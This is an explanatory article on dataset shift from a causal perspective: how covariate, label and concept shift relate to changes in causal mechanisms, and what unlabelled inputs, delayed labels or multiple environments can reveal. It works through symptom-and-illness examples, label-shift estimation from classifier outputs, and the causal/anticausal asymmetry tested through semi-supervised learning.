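# Which kinds of dataset shift can be detected: causal accounts

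## Dataset shift described as change in a causal mechanism

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to fit a statistical model and the data to which the model is later applied. For example, a hospital may fit a model to last year's patients and apply it to this year's, or to the patients of another hospital. The distribution behind the training data is called the source, and the one behind the later data is called the target. Textbook methods assume that the two are the same. When they differ, a model's predictions may become less accurate while its confidence stays the same, so it matters which differences a system can detect by itself and what it must observe to detect them.

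In causal accounts, each variable has a mechanism, the process that produces it from its direct causes, and a dataset shift is a change in one or more of these mechanisms. Storkey's (2009) chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* is an early statement of this view. It gave each common form of shift its own causal model and described shift as an "interventional change" to some variable, possibly a hidden one.

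Suppose 10% of patients have an illness, and a symptom appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the well. Out of 1,000 patients, 80 are ill and have the symptom, and 180 are well and have it. So 260 patients, or 26%, have the symptom, and 31% of them are ill. Of the 740 without it, only 20 are ill, just under 3%. A model that predicts the illness (the label, Y) from the symptom (the input, X) has to learn these two probabilities of illness, 31% with the symptom and 3% without it.

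### The statistical names

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X) = P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$$

Let P(X) be the distribution of inputs, P(Y) the distribution of labels, P(Y|X) the distribution of labels for a given input, and P(X|Y) the distribution of inputs for a given label. Types of shift are usually named according to which of these distributions change. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, which older papers call prior probability shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Concept shift is any change in P(Y|X), whatever the cause, and it is called pure when P(X) stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, mention sepsis, whose official definition changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so the same patient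 with the same measurements could be labelled differently afterwards.

These names describe distributions, and they overlap. Suppose the illness becomes twice as common and nothing else changes. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are now ill and 160 of those have the symptom, as do 160 of the 800 well patients. The symptom appears in 32% of patients, and half of those who show it are ill. The illness produces the symptom exactly as before, so P(X|Y) has not changed, but P(Y|X) has risen from 31% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) equals P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), so it depends on the prevalence P(Y). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) remarks that one might expect P(Y|X) to stay the same, since what it means to belong to a class has not changed.

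Label shift is therefore nearly always concept shift as well. The exception is a symptom that everyone who is ill has and no one who is well has. P(Y|X) is then 1 or 0 at any prevalence, so a change in prevalence can satisfy the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, also describes this degenerate case. González and colleagues exclude it by defining covariate shift to also require a change in P(X|Y).

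Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected rival definitions of covariate shift and found one that required P(Y|X) to change, whereas most authors require it to stay the same. They proposed tying the names to the direction of cause and effect. They reserved "covariate shift" for problems where the input causes the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and "prior probability shift" for problems where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. They set aside cases in which both factors change at once as rare and, for the time being, impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues write that in healthcare such joint shifts are more common than not. Part of this disagreement may come from how the joint distribution is factored. Doubling the prevalence of an illness changes one factor of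 P(Y)P(X|Y) but both factors of P(X)P(Y|X), and the statistics alone give no reason to prefer either factoring.

### Mechanisms and interventions

A causal graph does favour one. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect; the direct causes of a variable are its parents. For the patients the graph is illness → symptom. Predicting the illness from the symptom is thus anticausal learning, from effect to cause, while causal learning predicts an effect from its causes. A structural causal model adds the mechanisms to the graph. It gives each variable a value by a function of its parents and a noise term of its own:

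$$X_i := f_i(pa_i, U_i)$$

Here pa_i stands for the parents of X_i, and the noise terms U_i are independent of one another. In the example, let each patient have two random numbers between 0 and 1. The patient is ill if the first is below 0.1. The patient shows the symptom if the second is below 0.8, for someone ill, or below 0.2, for someone well. Only the factorization P(Y)P(X|Y) follows this causal order, with one factor for each mechanism. As Storkey observes, the choice between P(Y)P(X|Y) and P(X)P(Y|X) has no consequences if nothing changes, and a model of P(Y|X) can predict well whichever variable is the cause. When a mechanism changes, its factor in the causal factorization changes too, and other conditional distributions change as a result.

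An intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a fixed value, which removes the arrows into it. If a drug gave every patient the symptom, the symptom would no longer depend on the illness, and only 10% of those showing it would be ill, the same share as in the whole population. A soft intervention keeps the arrows but replaces the function f_i. A pollen season might raise the frequency of the symptom among healthy patients from 20% to 40%, after which 44% of all patients would show it and 18% of those would be ill. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, define a shift in mechanism this way, as an arbitrary change in the distribution of a variable given its parents. They also consider narrower shifts, such as a change in a variable's mean or in the strength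 of a single arrow.

Label shift is then a soft intervention on the label when the label causes the input, and covariate shift is a soft intervention on the input when the input causes the label. Storkey illustrates covariate shift with a forecast of lung cancer five years ahead, based on how much a person smokes now. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk at a given level of smoking (leaving aside confounding and passive smoking, as Storkey does). Concept shift can start in the label's mechanism when inputs cause labels, or in the input's mechanism when labels cause inputs, as in the pollen example.

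Dataset shift can also start in a variable the model was not given. A model trained on hospital patients with pneumonia learned that asthmatics were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send asthmatics straight to intensive care. Subbaswamy and colleagues draw this as a graph in which one mechanism, the admission policy P(intensive care | asthma), differs between source and target. The chance of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care is the same in both. Without a record of who went to intensive care, the model could only learn P(death | pneumonia, asthma), which changes with the policy. The hospital wanted to use the model to decide whom to admit, but the learned association is dangerous at that point because no patient has had intensive care yet.

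Calling a shift an intervention asserts little by itself. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), a paper on agents that plan from partial observations, proves that for any two conditional distributions, some soft intervention turns one into the other, and adds that different interventions can produce the same result. The substantive claim is that the other mechanisms do not change. This claim usually rests on the assumption that mechanisms are independent, so that a change in one carries no information about the rest.

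### One signature, several origins

In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) classify shifts in data streams, usually called drift, by the part of the causal model that changed. Exogenous drift changes the distribution of a root variable, one without parents. Endogenous drift changes the function by which a variable depends on its parents, and is called target drift when that variable is the label. Confounder drift changes a common cause of input and label. Structural drift adds or removes an arrow in the causal graph, as when a new tax begins to affect demand for a product, which had previously depended only on price.

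They match exogenous drift with covariate shift and the other four kinds with changes in P(Y|X). The match fails when the label is a root. An increase in illness in the population is exogenous drift by their definition, but it raises P(Y|X) from 31% to 50%. Exogenous drift also changed both P(X) and the estimate of P(Y|X) in their simulations, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. They estimated P(Y|X) by fitting a separate logistic regression to each window of the stream. If logistic regression is misspecified for these data, meaning that no logistic regression model matches the true process, a change in P(X) alone can change the fit.

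Butler and colleagues group dataset shifts in hospitals into changes in the patient population, changes in how institutions select, treat and measure patients, and changes in how diseases are defined. In their fictional opening case, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs look different. Reweighting the old data to match the new inputs does not help, because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient. They note that a change in P(Y|X) may come from a changed mechanism, a shift in a hidden common cause, or selection, and that all three have the same statistical signature.

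The hidden common cause is the least obvious of these. Barboza and colleagues use the example of a treatment that doctors give more often to severe cases. Suppose half of all patients are severe, 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones are treated, and 50% of the treated severe patients and 90% of the treated mild ones recover. Then 58% of treated patients recover. If only a fifth of patients are severe the next year and nothing else changes, the figure rises to 70%, although the treatment is just as effective as before for each group. Someone without a record of severity may well credit the treatment for the rise. Even the recovery rate if everyone were treated would rise, from 70% to 82%, because fewer patients are severe.

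Selection affects which cases enter the data. Storkey models it with a variable v that equals 1 for the cases that enter the records, so the recorded distribution is proportional to P(v = 1 | x, y)P(x, y). The table shows this effect, in percentages of recorded patients, for a clinic that at first saw all patients equally often.

| What happened | Ill | Symptom among the ill | Symptom among the well | Show the symptom | Ill among those who show it |
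|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 80 | 20 | 26 | 31 |
| The illness becomes twice as common | 20 | 80 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| The ill become 2.25 times as likely as the well to attend | 20 | 80 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| Pollen doubles the symptom among the well | 10 | 80 | 40 | 44 | 18 |
| People with the symptom become three times as likely to attend | 17 | 92 | 43 | 51 | 31 |

If ill people merely become more willing to attend, the clinic ends up with the same records it would have if the illness had spread. No quantity of such records can distinguish the two explanations, even if every label is filled in. In statistical terms, the origin of the shift is not identifiable, meaning that the available data do not determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. When the symptom itself brings people in, the result is a covariate shift, although the label causes the input here and Moreno-Torres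 and colleagues reserve the name for cases where the input causes the label. Storkey shows more generally how to rewrite a selection model as a change in the mix of hidden sub-populations. The two models differ causally, in whether the measurement process or the causes changed.

A wrong guess about the origin of a shift does harm once somebody relies on it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, simulated two shifts in public data from a music service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. In one, recorded activity falls because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. In the other, people listen as much as before, but a failed join between two database tables fills the activity columns with zeros. The researchers then used two methods to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to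 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, without the new labels. Importance weighting reweights old labelled cases to resemble the new inputs, which assumes covariate shift. Optimal transport pairs new inputs with old cases and keeps the old labels, which assumes that only the recording has changed.

When people actually listened less, the average error in the estimated score was 0.01 with importance weighting, 0.41 with optimal transport, and 0.12 when assuming no change in the score. After the failed join, the errors were 0.16 with importance weighting, 0.05 with optimal transport, and 0.09 when assuming no change. When both happened at once, assuming no change had the smallest error, at 0.06, compared with 0.11 for importance weighting and 0.36 for optimal transport.

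### Detecting, locating and assessing

Detecting a shift means finding that something changed, locating it means identifying which mechanism changed, and assessing it means determining whether the change harms performance. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. Surveys already distinguish some such tasks. For example, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) treats detection, localisation and explanation separately.

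Detecting shifts without assessing their harm produces false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when the model's expected loss rises too far above its level under nominal conditions. Many changes in the inputs do not raise the loss that far. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN*, a study of models for tabular data, that two-sample tests, which compare old inputs with new ones, react to harmless and harmful changes alike. Their monitor also needs no new labels. It retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of old labelled cases. These goals conflict on familiar data but hardly interfere when the new data is sufficiently unfamiliar, and the resulting lower error on the old cases triggers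 the alarm. In tests on 14 datasets, the signal tracked a shift's harm more closely than its size. However, the supporting proof covers only extreme shifts, and "in-distribution" in their test means having the same distribution of inputs, so a pure concept shift gives the monitor no reason to raise an alarm, however harmful it is.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how to locate a shift, using customers whose activity depends on their demographics. If activity falls and the mix of customers changes, but each kind of customer is as active as before, the change in mix explains the fall. If the mix is steady, either the link between demographics and activity changed or some hidden cause did. Locating a shift does not establish how much it harms the model. Leest and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that a failed join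 may hardly matter to a model even if it empties a group of columns, while a short delay in another feature can hurt it badly.

Some methods detect a shift but only partly locate it. *WATCH* (2025) runs one monitor on the inputs alone and another that adapts to covariate shift and raises an alarm when adapting fails. If both go off, it diagnoses extreme covariate shift; if only the second goes off, it diagnoses concept shift. This separates changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y|X), but these are distributions, not mechanisms. If the illness became twice as common, both monitors should go off, given enough patients, because the rate of the symptom would rise from 26% to 32% and the share of people with the symptom who are ill would rise from 31% to 50%. *WATCH* would then diagnose covariate shift, even though the change was in how common the illness is.

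### What a system may observe

How much dataset shift a system can detect depends on the data it receives. It has the least to work with when it sees only inputs, as when a clinic sees how many people show a symptom but never learns who was ill. Some shifts then cannot be detected. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme example of a classifier for cats and dogs where all the labels flip but the pictures stay the same, so the inputs show no change.

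Labels usually come, but late or in small numbers. A bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a default only months after making the loan. Storkey thought even a few labels from the target domain were very valuable, and wrote that in most realistic settings a practitioner would be negligent to deploy a model without checking it against some. The main exception was a one-off forecast, such as a pollster's prediction of an election, where the labels arrive too late to use.

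A system may also have data from several environments. Each environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a year, in which the distribution is constant. Subbaswamy and colleagues assume that all environments share one causal graph and differ in some of its mechanisms. Butler and colleagues represent these differences in the graph with a square node that indexes the environment and has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may vary. Comparing environments reveals invariant relations, which are conditional distributions that are the same in every environment considered. A later departure from an invariant relation is informative in a way that a change within a single dataset is not.

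Finally, a system's own actions can cause shifts in the data it sees. If a lender notices that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay more often and starts to lend on that basis, applicants will soon all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. An agent with a world model, an internal model of how its environment produces observations and responds to actions, has to allow for such effects. Actions can also supply evidence that passively collected data does not contain. A clinic that tests a random sample of the town, instead of waiting for patients to come, will find 10% ill if only attendance has changed and 20% if the illness has spread.

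## The view that the direction of cause and effect decides what inputs reveal

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argued that what a system can learn about a shift from inputs alone depends on whether those inputs are causes or effects of the label. The distribution of the inputs carries no information about the relation the model has to learn if they are causes, such as smoking habits in a forecast of lung cancer, but it usually does if they are effects, such as the symptoms of an illness. The paper covers the simplest case, one cause and one effect with no hidden common cause. It proves no theorems, and its argument rests on one assumption about causes and mechanisms.

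### The independence of cause and mechanism

If C is the cause and E is the effect, the assumption is that P(E|C) contains no information about P(C), and vice versa. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, separate this into two claims, that changing one mechanism does not change the others and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. Their example is altitude and temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A model of temperature given altitude should therefore work in both countries, while a model of altitude given temperature may not.

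The independence here is between distributions. The variables themselves can be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are. To make "no information" precise, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Cause and mechanism are independent if, up to a constant,

$$K(P(C,E)) = K(P(C)) + K(P(E|C))$$

so that describing the two together saves nothing over describing them separately. No algorithm can compute K, so nobody can check this equation directly.

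In causal learning, the inputs are causes, so unlabelled inputs give information only about P(X), which has no bearing on P(Y|X). A researcher cannot learn how often smoking leads to cancer just by asking people about their smoking, however many people take part. Likewise, a Bayesian whose prior beliefs about P(X) and P(Y|X) are independent will not change their beliefs about P(Y|X) after seeing any number of inputs. If the prior links the two, the inputs do change those beliefs, but not necessarily for the better. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) reports simulations with randomly chosen parameters for cause and mechanism, in which extra samples of the cause slowed down the learning of the mechanism when the prior correlated the two.

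In anticausal learning the inputs are effects, and their distribution combines both mechanisms:

$$P(x) = \sum_y P(x|y)\,P(y)$$

By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) depends on the same two factors. In the symptom example, if π is the prevalence of the illness, the share of patients with the symptom is 0.80π + 0.20(1 − π), or 0.20 + 0.60π. A doctor who knows how often the ill and the well show the symptom, and who counts it in 26% of patients, can work out without any diagnoses from that clinic that 10% of patients are ill, as are 31% of those with the symptom.

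The asymmetry is clearer in a case without noise. Suppose the cause is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the effect is its square. Half of all causes lie below 0.5, so half of all effects lie below 0.25. Someone who sees only the effects, and assumes that the causes are evenly spread, can infer that an effect of 0.25 came from a cause of 0.5, and can recover the whole inverse function in this way. The effects are denser where the function is flatter, so their distribution depends on the function, while the causes are evenly spread whatever the function is. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes a later result that if a certain measure of dependence is zero in the causal direction, it must be positive in the anticausal direction. The effects must then contain some information about the function, but not necessarily enough to be useful.

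The assumption is plausible for a mechanism that "does not care what we feed into it", as Schölkopf and colleagues put it. It is less plausible where people adapt the causes to the mechanism. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classroom, where the person asking a question may know the person answering and adjust the question to suit them.

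A hidden common cause can also violate the assumption. In the earlier example, doctors give the treatment more often to severe cases, so the fall in severe cases lowers the share of patients treated from 50% to 32%. It also raises the recovery rate among the treated. A change in P(X) therefore signals a change in P(Y|X), even though treatment is a cause of recovery. Schölkopf and colleagues accept this, and group confounded problems with anticausal ones.

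### Which changes show in the inputs

The table sets out what follows for each direction and each changed mechanism, assuming no hidden common causes and no selection.

| Direction | What changed | Does P(X) move? | Does the old predictor fail? | Can it be repaired without new labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | How common each input is | Yes | The true relation still holds, but the fitted model may suit the new inputs badly | Yes, by reweighting old cases, if they cover the new inputs |
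| Causal | How inputs produce labels | No | Yes | No |
| Causal | Both | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anticausal | How common each label is | Yes, if different label mixes always give different inputs | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Anticausal | How labels produce inputs | Usually, but changes can cancel | Usually | Only with further assumptions |
| Anticausal | Both | Usually, but changes can cancel | Usually | Only with stronger assumptions |

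In causal learning, monitoring only the inputs therefore can't show whether P(Y|X) has changed. An alarm on P(X) goes off when people start to smoke less, even though the risk at each level of smoking is the same. It doesn't go off if cigarettes only become more dangerous. If both happen at once, it goes off, but the inputs don't distinguish this from the harmless case in which people only smoke less. In anticausal learning, a change in the inputs usually means that P(Y|X) has changed too.

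Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the prediction rule may need adapting even when P(Y|X) is unchanged. With finite data, a learning method may produce a simple function that fits well where the old inputs were common but badly where the new ones are. Even a perfect model may make more errors on the new inputs if more of them fall where the outcome is nearly random.

von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, point out that the usual covariate shift assumption already implies a causal direction. Suppose the environment changes the distribution of an input directly. If the label also causes that input, then for a given input the environment carries information about the label. In the pollen example, someone with the symptom is less likely to be ill during pollen season. P(Y|X) can stay the same in general only if such an input is a cause of the label. The argument concerns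 changes from outside, and does not cover selection: the clinic where the symptom itself brought people in had a covariate shift although the illness caused the symptom.

The table's anticausal rows have two kinds of exception. In the first, changes cancel out. Suppose the illness becomes twice as common, but in a milder form that produces the symptom in only 50% of the ill. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill with the symptom and 160 are well with it, so 26% show it, as before. Yet 38% of those with the symptom are now ill, up from 31%, as are 14% of those without it, up from 3%. Changes within a single mechanism can also cancel out. If the illness stays at its original rate, but the symptom falls from 80% to 44% among the ill and rises from 20% to 24% among the well, the total is still 26%. Exact cancellation requires a coincidence, but near-cancellation requires less of one, and a small sample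 will not reveal the slight change that remains.

The second kind arises when P(X|Y) is not injective. Schölkopf and colleagues call a conditional distribution injective if no two different distributions of the cause produce the same distribution of the effect. When the variables have finitely many values, P(X|Y) is a matrix with one column for each label. It is injective if and only if no column is a weighted sum of the others, so it cannot be injective when the effect X has fewer possible values than the cause Y.

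Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with illness A, 50% of people with illness B and 20% of well people. The symptom is then as common among people with B as in a group where half have A and half are well. It appears in 26% of patients at a clinic where 10% have A and the rest are well, and also at a clinic where 20% have B and the rest are well. If a clinic changed from the first mix to the second, nobody could detect the change from this symptom alone, however many patients they examined, even though neither illness had changed.

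### Estimating label shift from a classifier's outputs

Under label shift, one can estimate the new P(Y) without modelling the inputs in detail. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, do this with any classifier whose confusion matrix is invertible, even a biased or inaccurate one. They imagine a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January it flags 5% of patients. The true share may be higher, because the detector was trained when cases were rare.

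They make three assumptions. P(X|Y) is the same in source and target, every label that occurs in the target also occurs in the source, and the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix records how often each output goes with each true label. Let ŷ be the classifier's output, and write p for probabilities in the source and q for those in the target. The output depends only on the input, and each label produces inputs as before, so each label also produces outputs as before: q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). Summing over the labels gives

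$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p(\hat{y}|y)\,q(y) = \sum_y p(\hat{y},y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The left side comes from running the classifier on unlabelled target data. The joint probabilities p(ŷ, y) come from labelled source cases held out from training. With k labels, this gives k equations in k unknown weights w(y), and inverting the matrix of joint probabilities gives the weights.

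Take a classifier that calls everyone with the symptom ill, and suppose the share it flags rises from 26% to 38%. Since the share is 0.20 + 0.60π, the new prevalence is

$$\pi = \frac{0.38 - 0.20}{0.80 - 0.20} = 0.30$$

or 30%. The weights are 3 for the ill and 0.78 for the well, so retraining should count each old case of illness three times and each old healthy case about three quarters of a time. The corrected model puts the chance of illness at 63% with the symptom and 10% without it, where the old one had 31% and 3%.

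The method would fail with a classifier that calls a patient ill only when the probability exceeds 50%. At the original prevalence, that classifier would call nobody ill, so one row of its confusion matrix would be all zeros. Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities in that case. The old model's average predicted probability is 25% among the ill and 8% among the well. When prevalence rises to 30%, the overall average rises only from 10% to 13%. Reading that average as the prevalence would badly understate the outbreak, but the same calculation with these figures again gives 30%.

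How precise the estimate is depends on how well the classifier separates the labels. Lipton and colleagues prove, for n labelled source cases and m unlabelled target cases, that with high probability

$$\|\hat{w} - w\|^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right)$$

where ŵ is the estimate of the weights, C is a constant and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero if the classifier cannot tell some labels apart. In the symptom example, the calculation divides any error in the observed rate by 0.60. With 1,000 new patients the standard error of the prevalence is about 2.6 percentage points. If the symptom appeared in 30% of the ill instead of 80%, the divisor would be 0.10 and the standard error about 13 points.

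The same argument yields a test for label shift. Under the three assumptions, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution in source and target exactly when the labels do, so the test can compare outputs instead of high-dimensional inputs. Lipton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, removing some of the fives from the training and validation data. With half of the fives removed, their test detected the shift more reliably than a leading test on the images themselves, and training the classifier for longer made the test more sensitive. They simulated label shift in all their experiments, so the results confirm that the method works when its main assumption holds, but don't show how often it holds.

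A difference in outputs is evidence of some shift even without the assumption, but the estimate of prevalence is then unreliable. When the pollen season raised the symptom rate to 44%, the estimate would be that 40% were ill, when the true figure is 10%. A rise to 38% could also have other explanations, and checking the assumption requires inputs with more detail than a single symptom.

*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) shows that small violations do limited damage to another common method, maximum likelihood, which picks the label shares that make the new inputs most probable. If a small fraction of the new cases comes from an unrelated distribution, the resulting error depends on the size of that fraction, whatever the distribution is. A few patients with a disease absent from the training data would therefore cause limited error. A pollen season would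 be a larger violation because it changes the symptom rate for everyone who is well.

Lecestre also measures how far apart the labels' inputs are, using the smallest distance between any mixture of some labels' inputs and any mixture of the rest. This distance is 0.6 in the original symptom example and zero in the example with illnesses A and B, where label shares are not identifiable.

### Locating the change from effects alone

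Label-shift estimation assumes that P(Y) is what changed. Schölkopf and colleagues also consider how to decide this, under the heading "localizing distribution change". Suppose a researcher has old pairs of causes and effects but only effects from the new distribution, and wants to know whether P(C) or P(E|C) has changed. They assume an additive noise model,

$$E = \phi(C) + N_E$$

in which a fixed function φ turns the cause into a value and independent noise N_E is added. They further assume that φ is the same before and after, and that either the distribution of the cause or that of the noise has changed, but not both.

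The distribution of a sum of two independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions, written with a star:

$$P(E) = P(\phi(C)) * P(N_E)$$

Deconvolution reverses this, recovering one part from the sum and the other part. One version of their method assumes the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. For example, a blood test might average 10 in well patients and 16 in ill ones, with noise of standard deviation 2. These figures come from the old labelled cases, of which 90% were well and 10% ill. The researcher then removes wider and wider Gaussian noise from the distribution of the new readings, stopping at the last width that leaves a valid distribution, without negative probabilities. The result is a spike at 10 and a spike at 16. If the spikes now contain 80% and 20% of the patients and the noise still has standard deviation 2, the illness has spread. If the spikes still contain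 90% and 10% but the noise now has standard deviation 3, the test has become less precise.

This works only if φ(C) is indecomposable, meaning it is not a convolution of two non-trivial distributions. A distribution with two spikes meets this condition, but a bell-shaped spread of true blood pressures does not, so the procedure would remove it along with the noise.

The other version uses the Fourier transform, which represents a distribution by its spectrum, a function of frequency. Convolving two distributions multiplies their spectra, so the effect's spectrum is zero wherever the spectrum of φ(C) or of the noise is zero. A uniform distribution of width w has zeros at nonzero multiples of 1/w. If φ(C) is uniform with width 2 and the noise is uniform with width 3, the effect's spectrum has zeros at nonzero multiples of 1/2 and of 1/3. If the zeros at 1/2 and 3/2 remain in the new data but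 those at 1/3 and 2/3 have disappeared, only the noise has changed.

Once the researcher knows whether the cause or the noise changed, they can correct the predictor. If the cause changed and P(X|Y) is injective, the researcher inverts P(X|Y) to get the new P(Y) and applies Bayes' rule. If the noise changed, the researcher deconvolves the distribution of the new effects with the old P(φ(C)) to get the new noise distribution, and from that the new P(X|Y).

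The answer depends heavily on the assumption that φ is fixed. If a thermometer starts to read one degree too high, its readings are the same as if everyone's temperature had risen by one degree. The method would wrongly attribute the change to the patients, because it assumes that φ stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues call these "rough ideas". They offer them to show that suitable assumptions make the problem solvable, and did not test them on data.

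Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, also ask what happens when both mechanisms change. They derive how fast a predictor's excess risk, its expected loss above that of the best possible predictor, shrinks with m labelled source cases and n unlabelled target cases. In causal learning with k possible inputs, it shrinks in proportion to k/m if P(Y|X) is unchanged, but does not shrink to zero if P(Y|X) has changed. Neither result depends on n. In anticausal learning with k′ labels, excess risk shrinks like 1/n + k′/(n+m) under label shift. It shrinks like (k′+1)/n even when P(Y) and P(X|Y) have both changed, so unlabelled target cases alone would be enough to bring it towards zero.

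That last result needs the mixture of effects to be identifiable, which Wu and colleagues note is a strong condition. A single yes-or-no symptom does not meet it, because one observed rate cannot determine three unknowns, namely the prevalence and the symptom's frequency in each of the two groups. If the blood test readings in each group are known to be Gaussian, a large enough sample determines the two bell curves and the share of people in each, but not which curve belongs to the ill. Researchers can settle that with an extra assumption, such as that the ill have higher readings.

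### Inputs that include both causes and effects

Real diagnoses use risk factors as well as symptoms. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) extends the argument to this case. Let X_C be the causes of the label and X_E its effects, which the causes may also influence directly. The joint distribution has one factor for each mechanism: P(X_C) for the causes, P(Y|X_C) for the label, and P(X_E|X_C, Y) for the effects.

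The last two factors determine P(Y|X_C, X_E), which is what the model has to predict, and the first is irrelevant to it. Unlabelled data cannot show the last two factors separately, but it does show what they jointly produce:

$$P(X_E|X_C) = \sum_y P(X_E|y,X_C)\,P(y|X_C)$$

All the information that unlabelled data holds about the prediction is therefore in how the effects depend on the causes.

Their paper is about learning without a shift, but the same reasoning applies to monitoring. Suppose a third of the clinic's patients have a risk factor, and that 20% of them and 5% of the others are ill, so that 10% are ill overall, as before. The symptom then appears in 32% of patients with the risk factor and 23% of those without it. If the share with the risk factor doubles to two thirds, the symptom becomes more common overall, at 29%, but stays at 32% and 23% within the groups. If instead the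 illness becomes twice as common in both groups, the rates within them rise to 44% and 26%. Records of the risk factor alone would not show this second change, while records of the symptom alone would show a rise in both cases. With both records, the clinic can distinguish a change in the mix of patients from a change in the mechanisms that produce the illness or the symptom, though a rise within the groups could still come from either mechanism.

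*Semi-Generative Modelling* applies this view to shifts that affect only the causes X_C, and assumes that they influence the effects X_E only through the label Y. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog fit P(Y|X_C) and P(X_E|Y) to labelled source cases while requiring the two together to reproduce the relation between causes and effects in the unlabelled target data. The unlabelled data therefore help fit the model itself, whereas reweighting uses them only to adjust the importance of source cases.

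Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, add a third kind of input, the "spouse", which is another cause of one of the label's effects. Pollen is a spouse of the illness because both cause the symptom. The pollen count alone carries no information about who is ill, but the way the symptom varies with the pollen count does. Across the possible combinations of causes, effects and spouses, they find that unlabelled data can help except when all the relevant inputs are causes. They assume that the causal graph is known. A monitor built on this reasoning also needs the graph, because mistaking a symptom for a risk factor would put the shift in the wrong row of the table.

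### Evidence from semi-supervised learning

Researchers have tested the view mainly through semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones from the same distribution. There is no shift in this setting. But if P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X) in causal learning, extra unlabelled inputs should not improve the model there, though they may in anticausal learning.

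In their 2012 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed the results of three published studies and ran no new experiments. They used their own judgement to sort the datasets into three groups: causal, anticausal or confounded, and unclear. A dataset went into the second group if at least one feature was an effect of the target or confounded with it. The first study compared 11 semi-supervised methods with ordinary classifiers on eight datasets, only one of them causal. The second tested self-training, in which a model labels new cases and then learns from them, on 26 datasets, three of them causal. In both studies, unlabelled data helped on several anticausal or confounded datasets and made no significant difference on the causal ones.

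The third study covered regression on 31 datasets. Before analysing the results, Schölkopf and colleagues judged seven of the datasets to be anticausal and nine to be causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the lowest value a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets). On the nine causal datasets, unlabelled data usually helped little (p = 0.6523), though so few datasets could hardly establish that the gain was zero. The researchers call their analysis preliminary.

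A small gain from unlabelled inputs on a causal dataset would not refute the independence assumption. As the paper on the conditional cluster assumption explains, unlabelled inputs can reduce a model's average loss even in causal learning, because they show which inputs are common and so where accuracy matters most. This helps particularly when the model is misspecified.

von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues also tried methods that use the relation between causes and effects, on three synthetic datasets and two medical ones. One of these methods beat a logistic regression trained only on labelled cases on all five. On the heart disease data its accuracy was 72%, against 53% for the regression, but a standard semi-supervised method that ignored the causal structure reached 75%. Two other causal methods, which assumed a specific form for the distributions, did slightly worse than the regression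 there, probably because that form was wrong.

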